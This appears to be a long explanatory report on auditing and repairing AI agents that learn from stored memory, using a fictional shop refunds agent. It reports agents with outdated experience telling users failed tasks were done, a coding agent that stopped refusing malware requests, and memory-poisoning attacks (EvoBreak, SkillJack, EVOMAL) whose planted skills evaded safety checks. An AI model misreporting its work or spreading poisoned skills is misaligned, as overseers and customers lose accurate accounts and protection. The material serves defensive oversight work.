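The log narrows the search to a few entries, but it doesn't show which of them affected the agent's behavior. To find out, the shop has to replay the request with entries removed, using the same model and prompt and the recorded tool replies. Removing entries one at a time can miss the cause when two of them have the same effect, as with the two gift-card episodes in the previous section.

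Suppose the agent improperly refunded a toaster on day 38 after reading three episodes: the lamp refund, a late mixer refund that had itself followed the lamp refund, and the ordinary headphones refund. The shop replays the toaster request with every combination of the three episodes. The figures are invented.

| Episodes in context | Late refund granted |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Headphones | 5% |
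| Lamp | 80% |
| Mixer | 80% |
| Lamp and headphones | 80% |
| Mixer and headphones | 80% |
| Lamp and mixer | 85% |
| All three | 85% |

Taking out only the lamp lowers the rate from 85% to 80%, and so does taking out only the mixer, but removing both brings it down to 5%. A fairer measure is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages an entry's effect over every order in which the entries could be added. The headphones have no effect in any order, so the lamp's share is

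½ × [(80 − 5) + (85 − 80)] = 40 percentage points.

The mixer's share is also 40, and together they account for the whole rise from 5% to 85%.

Entries that are harmless alone can also cause harm together. One episode might show that the shop waives the 30-day limit when the carrier admits a delay. Another might show the agent accepting a customer's word about a delivery problem. An agent that draws on both might refund anyone who says a parcel was late. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes an attack called EvoBreak that exploits this by giving an agent experiences that become harmful only in combination.

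Three entries have eight combinations, so running each one 20 times takes 160 runs, which is enough to find large effects. Ten entries have 1,024 combinations, so the shop would do better to remove all the suspects at once, confirm that the behaviour stops, and then restore them in groups to see when it returns. It should also repeat the final test with the normal search switched on, so that the agent can retrieve other episodes in place of the removed ones.

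### Quarantine before deletion

To quarantine an episode, the shop removes it from the searchable store but keeps it and its links to other episodes. This is quick and easy to reverse, so the shop can do it on suspicion, before the reruns are finished. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends quarantining an item and recording its lineage before deleting anything, because deleting it too soon can destroy the evidence investigators need to find its descendants.

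A good log makes the descendants easy to find, but there are too many of them. If the agent reads three episodes for every task and stores each result, the average episode has three children. Within three generations it could have up to 39 descendants, and within seven up to 3,279, although some of these would be the same episodes reached by different routes. If the shop quarantined everything the lamp episode might have influenced, it could soon lose much of the agent's memory.

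The shop can separate exposure from harm by checking each descendant against the rule that the original episode broke. A few lines of code can find every descendant in which the agent paid a refund after day 30 without a valid exception, and the shop should quarantine those immediately. For the rest, reviewing a sample and running probes may be enough. The shop should also run this code on episodes with no link to the lamp. If it finds many such refunds there, the lamp episode was not the only cause.

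Some descendants of the harmful memory won't appear in the log. The agent may have promised an exception in an email, left a note in a customer's record, or passed a rule to another agent. Correcting the shop's memory store won't correct a partner company's copy, which the shop may have no authority to change. A report on the repair should therefore list what nobody could check. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that any claim of recovery applies only to the descendants that investigators found.

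### Repairing the descendants

Leake and Whitehead could repair a house price by recalculating it from the corrected parent. A past refund can't be repaired this way because it happened. The agent refunded the toaster on day 38, and a model should not rewrite the episode to show a refusal. The shop can correct the verdict by changing "success" to "breach". The episode can then go into the archive for investigators, while the shop decides separately what it owes the customer.

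A lesson is easier to replace because it can be rewritten from the remaining episodes. The shop should quarantine the late refunds first to avoid reproducing errors in the way described earlier.

Attack experiments show that deleting only the original harmful records works poorly. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* reports on SkillJack, an attack in which agents turned harmful records into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks that worked through those skills still succeeded. Safety checks detected 98.5% of the harmful records but only 11.4% of the skills that came from them. In another experiment, EVOMAL, eight planted skills led agents to write between 31 and 64 new harmful ones, depending on the model. Accidental harm can spread in the same way, though perhaps less efficiently because nobody designed it to spread.

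Repair can also make an agent worse at harmless tasks. SafeEvolve, a defence that the same survey covers, rewrites unsafe instructions in skills and retires skills with bad records. In tests on two systems, it cut the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved an unsafe skill from 35.3% to 8.7%. The success rate of attacks that carried over into new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. But success on harmless tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%, so the repair had removed a good deal of useful learning.

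A shop with good snapshots of its memory store could instead restore one from before the lamp refund. That would remove every descendant of the lamp memory from the store, including any the log had missed, but it would also discard a quarter's learning, about 27,000 episodes. The shop could recover some of that learning by readmitting the episodes in which the agent had read neither the lamp memory nor any of its descendants.

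### Retesting after the agent resumes learning

After the repair, the shop should compare snapshots as it would after a routine clear-out, using probes for both ordinary and late requests. Because a harmful rule can survive in different words, testers should also try paraphrases of the original request and have a model write new lessons from the repaired store.

A clean result that day may not last. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* proposes letting the agent learn again for a fixed number of updates, then repeating the same probes. If late refunds reappear, the log can help the shop tell whether a descendant of the harmful memory survived or the agent picked up the habit from a new episode. The shop might retest after 1,000 new episodes and again after 5,000, and report how far it tested.

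There is little research on how well any of this works. The survey, published in October 2026, drew on 683 papers and found only sparse evidence on repairing what came from a harmful memory or testing agents after they resume learning. It also graded 12 groups of benchmarks and safety studies by what they test. Eleven directly tested whether stored material becomes active again. None directly tested whether a rollback worked or whether deletion had removed an item's influence, although a few partly tested one or the other. None tested whether a user could challenge a stored item and get it corrected.

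### Readable memory and changed weights

Some people argue that an agent that learns through memory is easier to oversee than one that learns through changes to its weights, and the argument is strong for repair. The shop can remove the lamp episode, keep the agent's other memories, and run the same request with and without it. Engineers can return a retrained model to an earlier version, but they can't easily remove one bad example and keep everything else the training taught. A change to the weights can also affect many unrelated tasks. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the resulting fault may look like an ordinary limitation of the model unless the operator has recorded which version was running.

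The argument is weaker where it relies on people reading the memory. The coding agent that stopped refusing requests for malware had learned only harmless bug-fixing strategies, and a careful reader would have approved every one. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. Of the 12 software developers interviewed, 11 could not tell whether their coding agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. One developer opened the agent's memory list and found more than a thousand lines.

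Their tool, MemoSync, shows which items the agent intends to use before it starts work. The agent cites items as it goes, and afterwards a separate branch of the conversation audits the whole exchange without relying on those citations. For each item, the audit reports whether it was violated, shaped the work, didn't apply, or had no visible effect. In one example, a stored rule required prices in whole cents, and the audit found that the agent had entered 12.5 for a $12.50 order instead of 1250.

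In a study with 132 participants, one group used MemoSync, one had an agent whose memory updated automatically, and one shared a text file with the agent that they could read and edit in full. When participants judged how accurately the agent remembered each item, those with the text file scored lowest, at 76.2%, against 87.1% with automatic memory and 93.6% with MemoSync. When they rated how far the agent had applied each item in its work, on a five-point scale, they were off by an average of 0.38 points with the text file, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.19 with MemoSync. The MemoSync group also produced better software, earning 59.8% of the available marks, against 51.1% and 47.7% in the other two groups.

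This is good evidence that access to a memory store doesn't by itself give people an accurate picture of it. The audit's contribution is less clear, because MemoSync also had participants approve new memories and choose which ones to use. Participants using MemoSync took about 70 actions to inspect the memory, compared with seven to nine in the other groups, but reported no heavier workload.

An audit of this kind would not have caught the lamp refund's influence, because it checks whether the agent followed its memories, and the agent did follow the lamp episode. The audit also works from the transcript, so it can judge that a memory shaped the work but cannot test what the agent would have done without it. The shop would need to check the action against the refund policy and rerun the request without the lamp episode to establish the cause.

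Readable memory is therefore easier to experiment on and repair, but overseers have to test its effects just as they would test a retrained model. The advantage disappears if the shop later trains the base model on its episodes. Any records of improper refunds still in memory would then influence the weights, where nobody can quarantine them one by one. The shop should finish tracing and repairing its episodes before it trains on them, and keep a copy of the model from before the training.

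## Noticing when stored experience has gone out of date

The lamp refund broke the shop's policy on the day the agent made it, but an episode can also be right when the agent stores it and become wrong later. Suppose that in March the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. Hundreds of stored episodes show the agent refunding purchases after 20 or 25 days, all correctly at the time, and the agent will now retrieve them for requests it should refuse. An admission rule can't prevent this because it checks each episode only once, when the agent stores it. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that current systems decide whether an entry is valid when they write it and don't specify when it stops being valid.

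In the same month, the shop starts selling electric bicycles, whose batteries customers can't return by ordinary post. The old episodes about kettles and headphones are still correct, but they are little help with a bicycle.

### Two regularities

Leake and Wilson (1999) described two assumptions behind all case-based reasoning: similar problems have similar solutions (problem-solution regularity), and new problems resemble the stored ones (problem-distribution regularity). The shorter refund period reduces only problem-solution regularity, since customers still make the same requests but the right answers have changed. The bicycles reduce only problem-distribution regularity.

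Wilson (2001), in *Case-Base Maintenance*, sets out a measure for each. For a sequence of n problems,

ProbDistReg = (number of problems with a stored case closer than δ) / n

where δ is the largest distance at which a case still counts as similar. For the other measure, let CCP(p) be the stored cases that the system rates as closest to problem p, and RCC(p) the cases that are really the most useful for it, within a tolerance ε. Then

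ProbSolnReg = (1/n) Σ |CCP(p) ∩ RCC(p)| / |CCP(p)|, summed over the n problems.

This is the average chance that the case the system picks is about as useful as the best one it could have picked.

Suppose 98% of the shop's requests have a close match (ProbDistReg), and the closest match is the right one to follow for 95% of requests (ProbSolnReg). If 12% of requests arrive between day 15 and day 30, the new refund period could cut ProbSolnReg to about 83% and leave ProbDistReg at 98%. If 10% of requests are then about bicycles, ProbDistReg falls to about 88%.

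ProbDistReg takes almost no extra computation, because the search already measures the distances. ProbSolnReg is harder to calculate, because a system that could easily identify the most useful case would have retrieved it in the first place. Wilson therefore suggests calculating it offline. ProbSolnReg also compares the chosen case only with others in the store. If the store contained no refusals, every episode would be equally wrong for a request on day 20 and the measure would stay high, so the shop should chart plain accuracy beside it.

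Wilson recommends acting on trends in ProbDistReg rather than single readings. Somebody should add cases if it is low and flat, but if it is low and rising, ordinary learning is already filling the gap.

When errors run steadily in one direction, it may be better to correct the old cases instead. Wilson tested this by predicting tuition fees at 1,302 colleges from the fees of similar colleges, while simulated inflation raised the fees. When the system's errors persisted, it fitted a line to them and used it to adjust each old case it retrieved. In one run of 15 years at 2% inflation, the average error was 18% with no learning, 17% when the system only learned new cases and 14% with the correction. When all the requests were about similar colleges, learning new cases alone did slightly better than the correction alone (13% against 14%), and using both reduced the error to 12%.

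This method works unusually well for smooth inflation. The shop's policy changed overnight, but the shop could still leave the old episodes unchanged and attach a note giving the old and new limits to each one as the agent retrieves it. Hiding the affected refunds from the search looks safer, since notes and warnings had weak effects in the experiments described earlier.

### Obsolete equipment and changing spam

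*A Case Study of Maintenance of a Commercially Fielded Case-Based Reasoning System* (Watson, 2001) describes the best-documented commercial example, an Australian firm that installs heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Its roughly 100 sales engineers used a program called Cool Air to find past installations similar to a new job. The store grew from about 10,000 cases in May 1998 to 19,791 two years later. Many were near-copies, such as records of identical houses in one development. A program found 98 groups of at least six cases that were at least 95% similar, and the firm kept one case from each group and archived the other 5,329.

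Obsolete equipment was easy to handle because the case records listed it. Whenever a product was withdrawn, the firm queried the database for installations that used it and archived them. But the records had no field for working practices, and some practices had never been written down, so nobody could tell which installations had used an outdated method. Watson reports this problem as unsolved. The shop can avoid it by recording the policy version, product and tool version with every episode from the start.

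Spam filters face faster change, because senders keep altering their messages. *A Concept Drift-Tolerant Case-base Editing Technique*, by Lu, Lu and colleagues, describes a filter that Delany and others published in 2005. The filter periodically edited its stored emails with the blame-based and redundancy steps described earlier. It also periodically reselected the features it used to compare emails, and rebuilt the whole system. The designers tested it on two collections of more than 10,000 emails, each covering about a year. Its store grew from 1,000 examples to 1,512 on one collection and 2,518 on the other, and it performed better than either keeping every email or keeping only recent ones.

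Lu and colleagues found a weakness in the blame-based step. It keeps a case if that case is needed to solve another one, so two outdated cases that can each be used to solve the other can both stay in the store while causing mistakes on nearby cases. Two old refunds from day 20 could both be kept this way.

### Noise or the first sign of change

After the shop shortens its refund period, the first correct refusal on day 20 will contradict hundreds of stored refunds. A cleaning program that deletes any episode that contradicts similar ones will delete this refusal and then the next. The agent could go on giving refunds for months because the program keeps removing the evidence that the policy has changed. But if the shop keeps every contradictory episode, it also keeps the agent's mistakes.

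Lu and colleagues first try to detect whether anything has changed. Their method compares two recent periods (30 days each, for email) to find the regions where the mix of cases has shifted most. It keeps new cases in those regions even if they look like errors, and applies the usual blame-based rule elsewhere.

The method records each case's last ten predictions and deactivates the case when an 80% confidence interval for its accuracy is entirely below 50%. With ten predictions on record, that means two or fewer were right. The system keeps scoring a deactivated case and restores it if eight of ten predictions are right. This helps when an old pattern recurs, as the shop's Christmas returns might.

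On the changing email, this method let through less spam than blame-based editing alone and blocked no more legitimate mail. It scored 74.4% on 50 years of daily rain forecasts, compared with 72.1% for keeping every case, but the difference was not significant. Predicting a dry day every time would have scored 69%. On artificial data with sudden changes, its accuracy at first fell more sharply than that of two rival methods, then recovered quickly. The sharper fall was probably because the method preserved the old pattern until it detected the new one.

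The email results also show that a chart can suggest a filter is getting worse when only the mix of mail has changed. In one collection, legitimate mail fell from 128 of 534 messages in June to 19 of 495 in July, and every method's inbox contained a larger share of spam. If a filter had passed all legitimate mail and 5% of spam in both months, the legitimate share of its inbox would still have fallen from 86% to 44%.

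The refund policy should not cause this dilemma, because the shop knows when the policy changed. The dilemma matters more for unannounced changes, such as a payment provider altering its software.

### Agents that stop checking

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on such silent changes. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". On the next request, the agent uses the old name even though its tool description shows the new one. The service accepts the call but ignores the unknown field, so the stored event has no participants. The agent still tells the user that it has scheduled the meeting.

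Some changes kept the same range of values but altered what the values meant. For example, priority 1 might become the lowest priority instead of the highest. When the documentation didn't explain the meaning, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience. With complete documentation, agents with no experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, and agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 26–49%.

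The experienced agents rarely searched the documentation before their first action, doing so in at most 6% of runs whether or not their experience was still valid. When the documentation was complete, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

Announcing the update barely helped. Telling the agent to read the documentation worked only when that instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Having the agent check the result after acting worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. The services were built to accept outdated calls without an error, so these failure rates are higher than they would be with software that rejects bad requests.

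Stronger models also leave their memories out of date. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces, with 26 unannounced changes. After the first task that a change affected, no model had correctly recorded more than 37.6% of the updates it needed. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74.0 points out of 100 with its saved experience and 24.8 without it, but it scored 39.1 on the first tasks affected by a change.

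Task success can hide an outdated memory. If a delivery folder moves, an agent may find it by searching and finish the job, but leave the old location in memory. Huang and colleagues therefore score the agent's saved memories separately from the work it delivered. The shop could also check memories separately by reading a sample of them after each known change.

### Expiry dates

The simplest precaution is to let memories lose weight as they age. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule based on a Weibull curve, which in its usual form is

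w = exp[−(t/η)^κ]

where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, η sets how long memories last, and κ sets whether the weight falls early or late. Counting from the last retrieval is a poor choice for the refunds agent. An outdated refund that it retrieves every day would never age. The warning about the recalled heater, unread for a year, would drop to about 2% of its weight with η = 90 days and κ = 1.

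Counting from the date of storage avoids this, but no single lifetime suits every memory. *Caching for the Future* (2026) tested expiry rates that depend on the type of memory. At one long interval, accuracy on short-lived facts was 78% with expiry and 67% without it, though at the longest interval the gap shrank to two points. On stable facts, a system that retrieved everything regardless of age did better than one with expiry. The shop could let memories of carrier delays expire after a week and keep warnings about recalls indefinitely.

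*PACMI* (2026) notes that memory entries that no longer support current decisions can remain valid as historical records. For example, a customer who bought a kettle in February may still be entitled to the old 30-day period.

### Rechecking a memory before acting on it

Whether an agent should check a memory before using it depends on both the memory and what the agent is about to do, but an expiry date takes only the memory into account. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address stored 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably send some printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

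By their rule, a check is worth its cost only if the result could change the agent's decision. Suppose the refunds agent remembers a customer's bank account, which has a 20% chance of being out of date. Paying into the wrong account loses the whole refund. Passing the request to a person costs $20. A check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time.

If the agent pays a refund of θ dollars unchecked, its expected loss is 0.2θ. If it checks first, pays when the check confirms the account and otherwise passes the request on, the expected cost is

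1 + 0.01θ + 0.23 × 20 = 5.6 + 0.01θ.

The 0.01 is the chance that the account is wrong but the check confirms it, and the 0.23 is the chance that the check rejects the account. Paying without checking is cheapest for refunds below about $29, and checking first is cheapest between that amount and $1,440. Above $1,440, the agent should pass the request on without checking, because even a confirmed account is too likely to be wrong to justify paying that much.

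The researchers built this reasoning into a program called AMV-Guard, which sits between the agent's plan and its tools. It lists the facts that a proposed action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and chooses checks one at a time. It can then approve the action, decline it, or have the agent plan again.

To test the gate, the researchers had an agent store facts about a simulated phone, then secretly changed some of those facts or left them all the same. The agent planned from memory until it proposed an action with consequences. The researchers froze that action and let different policies decide how to handle it. They also tested a simpler version of the gate on AppWorld, where the agent worked through 100 tasks with accurate memories and with outdated ones.

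| Policy | Phone: harmful actions | Phone: cost of checks | AppWorld: harmful actions | AppWorld: cost of checks | AppWorld: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| Fixed plan of checks | 0% | 1.84 | 8.4% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

On the phone tasks, AMV-Guard approved every safe action and no harmful one, for a third less than the fixed plan. Checking everything worked less well than checking selectively, probably because some facts could not be checked and some checks gave wrong answers. But two-thirds of the proposed actions in this test were harmful, a far larger share than would be usual in a shop, so the savings may not carry over.

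The results on AppWorld were less favorable. The gate more than halved the harm, but it blocked nearly 30% of the safe actions, and the agent solved fewer tasks than it did with no checks. Someone also has to specify how bad each kind of mistake is, and the program can only check facts that it has listed. With unfamiliar tools and less structured descriptions, it missed 4–8% of the critical facts and approved harmful actions in 8–15% of cases. It might never list an assumption such as "The refund period is still 30 days", because no tool call mentions it.

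### Signals to chart

The shop can chart the similarity between each new request and the episodes the agent retrieves for it, which amounts to tracking ProbDistReg. The bicycles would show up as a drop in similarity within days, especially if the shop plots each product group separately. The chart would not reveal the shorter refund period because, as *PACMI* warns, an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to the request. A drop doesn't always mean trouble, since the base model may handle bicycles well from the policy text. The shop can check this by running the agent with nothing retrieved.

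The shop can detect the policy change by grouping requests by the age of the closest episode and comparing success rates. If requests that drew on episodes from before March start to fail more often, those episodes are suspect. The success rates have to be based on policy checks or the finance department's verdicts, because customer ratings would make the outdated episodes look better than the new ones. Even then, requests that draw on old episodes may fail more often because the agent retrieves those episodes mainly for rare requests, which are harder anyway. A lesson that a model rewrote yesterday may also rest on episodes from last year, so its age should be that of its oldest source.

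The most direct sign that a memory is out of date is that it conflicts with current evidence. A program can compare the refund limit, product status and tool version recorded in each retrieved episode with the current values, and count the mismatches. The agent itself is poor at judging whether a memory is still valid. Wang and colleagues cite *STALE* (2026), which tests whether models notice that new information has invalidated an old memory. The best model scored 55.2%, even when it was given the new information.

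The count misses anything the episode didn't record, such as Cool Air's working practices, and any change that no document mentions. It also can't show whether the episode or the help page is wrong, since the help page may be older. To detect changes in tools, the shop can compare results instead of documents. After every refund, ordinary code can read the amount and account from the payment system and compare them with what the agent told the customer.

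## What laws and company rules ask of agents that keep learning

Rules for AI products usually apply when a company buys, updates or relaunches one. The refunds agent can store ten thousand episodes without the shop doing any of these, so its growing memory may never trigger the rules. For each rule, an overseer needs to know whether growth in memory counts as a change that requires new approval.

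### Who the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III covers systems for certain sensitive uses, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex I covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. An agent that issues refunds for kettles almost certainly belongs to neither group, so the Act would not require a new assessment however much its memory changed.

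The answer would be different if the shop bought a similar agent to rank job applicants. The agent would store each ranking with the manager's verdict and retrieve similar episodes for the next vacancy. Employment is on the Annex III list, so the company that sells the agent (the provider) and the shop (the deployer) would both have duties.

Those duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until their provider significantly changes their design. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could collect tens of thousands of episodes without anyone changing how it stores or retrieves them. If "design" means only the methods for storing and retrieving episodes, the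 agent could keep learning under the exemption for years.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, do the assessment themselves, without an outside body. A "new approval" would therefore often mean that the provider checks its own product again.

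A new assessment is due after a "substantial modification". The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Article 43 also has an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Digital Omnibus left these provisions unchanged, according to the amendments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

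A provider probably can't satisfy the exception by writing that "the agent will learn from its episodes", because that describes how the agent will change but not how much its performance may change. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank with corporate members such as Apple and Microsoft, concludes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. If the hiring agent's documents allow its accuracy to vary by three percentage points between groups of applicants and the gap reaches ten, the exception no longer protects the provider.

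The second condition also covers changes to a system's intended purpose, but memory alone is unlikely to change that purpose, because the Act defines it by what the provider's documents state. For example, managers might start asking the hiring agent whom to promote, and the agent might answer more readily as it stores such requests, but the documents would still describe a tool for outside applicants.

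CERRE discusses a retailer that starts using its hiring tool for promotions and gives it staff records and a video feature. These changes would probably count as a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the new provider under the Act, with a provider's duties. Responsibility is much harder to assign when nobody reconfigures anything and the agent takes on the new role through its stored episodes. CERRE sees a similar problem with general-purpose agents that move into high-risk work on their own, since the rule assumes somebody chose the new use.

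### Do stored episodes count as learning?

The definitions in the Act don't include "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers an agent whose weights stay fixed.

On a narrow reading of the EU AI Act, an agent that only stores episodes does not continue to learn. Article 3 describes training data as data used for "fitting its learnable parameters", and storing an episode fits no parameters. A retrieved episode closely matches the definition of input data, which is whatever the system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. A larger store would then be more input to an unchanged system. Guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also refers to training throughout its chapter on systems that continue to learn, although it extends that category to systems that developers retrain in separate updates.

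Even this reading would cover some agents with a fixed base model. One version of Memento, for example, chooses cases with a small network whose parameters change with the agent's experience.

The broad reading is based on what the system does. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "adaptiveness after deployment", and the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". (Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but don't create duties.) The refunds agent fits this description when it offers store credit straight away because a card refund failed last time.

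The European Commission's *Article 15* also has a rule on feedback loops, which addresses learning systems whose outputs influence "input for future operations". Lawmakers may have been thinking of models retrained on their own outputs, but the words describe a memory store at least as well. Calling a stored episode "input" therefore doesn't rule out that the agent is learning.

The broad reading seems better, since the Act regulates whole systems and the memory store is part of the system. It would not require a new assessment after every episode, because growth the provider planned and documented is exempt. On the narrow reading, the provider would need no such plan and would not have the specific duty to limit feedback loops. A provider can avoid relying on either reading by documenting the expected growth and limits on behaviour in the first assessment. When CERRE published its analysis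 in June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### Feedback loops and monitoring after sale

Article 15 requires providers of learning systems to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will feed into later ones. Suppose the hiring agent gives low ranks to people with gaps in their employment. The manager interviews only the top five, hires one of them and is satisfied, so the agent stores the ranking as a success. The agent retrieves that ranking in its next search, and nobody learns how the low-ranked applicants would have done. Providers might meet this duty with the admission rules and delayed verdicts discussed earlier, but the article leaves the choice of measures to them.

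The Act doesn't define "biased" either. If the word refers only to unfair treatment of groups, the duty might not cover a stored mistake like the lamp refund, which favoured one customer at the shop's expense. Under the same article, a provider of a high-risk system would still have a general duty to make it resilient to errors.

Monitoring after sale is the strongest tool the Act gives an overseer, because it applies whether or not the agent counts as learning. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies. A provider that tests the agent only with an empty memory store hasn't evaluated the agent its customers use. The article doesn't prescribe snapshot tests or any other method. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance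 with a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

The system must also keep logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. For an agent with memory, this would require the same detailed log that the shop needs to trace a harmful episode.

Where relevant, monitoring has to cover interactions with other AI systems. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses software to score patients' surgical risk, and the vendor recalibrates the scores in an update that its change plan allows. A second system that uses those scores to set its alarms may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Two agents that share a memory store could affect each other in the same way, even if each one's growth stays within its own change plan.

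Providers often buy the memory service from another company. Under the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute, the two companies must specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. For a memory service, this could include exports of old snapshots and a record of what each search returned. The rule exempts most components that a supplier offers publicly under a free and open-source licence.

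The Act treats changes to the base model separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission uses thresholds based on computing power to decide when someone has substantially modified a general-purpose model. Storing episodes involves no training, so an agent could have a very large memory without approaching those thresholds.

A report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, discusses measuring how much a modified model's behaviour has changed, either by comparing its capabilities and answers directly or by using proxies for how it was altered. The report doesn't address unmodified models that read a growing memory store, but a direct comparison could also detect the effects of memory if testers ran the model with its store attached.

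### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, has a procedure for products that change after sale. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

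Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* divides a plan into three parts: the planned changes; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The table applies these parts to an invented medical product and to the refunds agent.

| Part of the plan | Software that finds fractures on X-rays | Memory of the refunds agent |
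|---|---|---|
| What will change | The manufacturer retrains the model on images from a new type of scanner | The shop adds a month of episodes that passed its admission rule |
| How the change will be tested | Known X-rays from old and new scanners, with a minimum accuracy for each | The same probes on the old and new snapshots, and with nothing retrieved |
| What the effect may be | The software finds more fractures but may raise more false alarms | The agent handles unusual payments better but may copy improper refunds |

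The main difficulty is that an agent's memory can change after every task, while under the FDA's procedure the manufacturer validates a change before introducing it. The shop could also validate changes first by releasing memory in versions. The agent would read from a frozen store, and new episodes would go into a second store that it couldn't search. The shop would test the two stores together, then release the combined store as the next version.

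At 300 refunds a day, a monthly release would contain up to 9,000 new episodes. The agent would repeat some avoidable mistakes for up to a month, but the memory of an improper refund also couldn't affect another customer until the next release. The shop would need a separate way to release urgent items, such as a product recall. This plan adapts an approach that the FDA designed for medical software, not for agents' memories.

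A plan can set the admission rule, the size of each release and the limits on behaviour, but nobody can list in advance what the episodes will contain. The plan also protects only against effects that its tests can detect. The coding agent described earlier became better at fixing bugs but refused far fewer requests for malware, so every release would have passed if the plan had tested only bug-fixing. Tests for a memory update therefore need to include requests outside the agent's usual work.

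The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas the provider of a hiring agent in the EU would normally approve its own plan. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the EU's AI Act and its older device rules together treat medical devices that keep learning.

### What AI companies have agreed to

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines for four of the accord's goals. They committed to hiring outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Deadlines for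 control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord isn't binding, according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It doesn't apply even informally to anyone outside the six companies, so it doesn't commit the shop to hiring an auditor for its refunds agent. An auditor could still examine the memory products that a signatory sells, depending on the auditor's instructions. If those instructions cover only the model, the audit will miss the same things as a safety test at launch.

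Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks, which describe when they evaluate their models, and system cards, which report the results for particular models. A customer whose agent has a memory should check in these documents whether a change in memory can trigger a new evaluation and whether the developer ran any tests with accumulated episodes. Such tests would be useful evidence about how the model responds to memory in general. But the shop's own memory store did not exist when the developer released the model, so the shop has to arrange a test with that store itself.

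## An audit worked through from launch to rollback

This example follows a new refunds agent through its first two months. The shop, the agent and their figures are fictional, and any figure from a real experiment appears with the study's name. The agent handles 300 requests a day, and about 200 of the resulting episodes pass the admission rule.

### Launch

Before launch, the engineer who runs the agent lists everything it could read in a later task and who can write each item. The list includes items outside the memory store, such as customer records, where the agent and the support staff can both leave notes that a later search may find. Customers in effect write to the memory too, because every episode contains their words. Ding and colleagues would add permissions, login credentials and promises already made to customers, all of which outlast a task and can shape the next one. The engineer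 turns off lesson-writing for now, so the store holds only episodes.

Every night, a program copies the whole store, along with the search settings, the policy text and the version of the base model. At about 10 kilobytes per episode, 60 nightly snapshots take up less than 4 gigabytes.

The auditor works in the finance department and doesn't report to the engineer. She assembles 800 probes. She draws 500 at random from requests that staff handled last year. Another 200 are refund requests made after the 30-day limit, 40 of them because a parcel came late. The other 100, such as a request for another customer's address, have nothing to do with refunds. She keeps a second set with the same mix to herself. She also puts twelve warnings, including one about a recalled heater, on the protected list and gives each its own probe.

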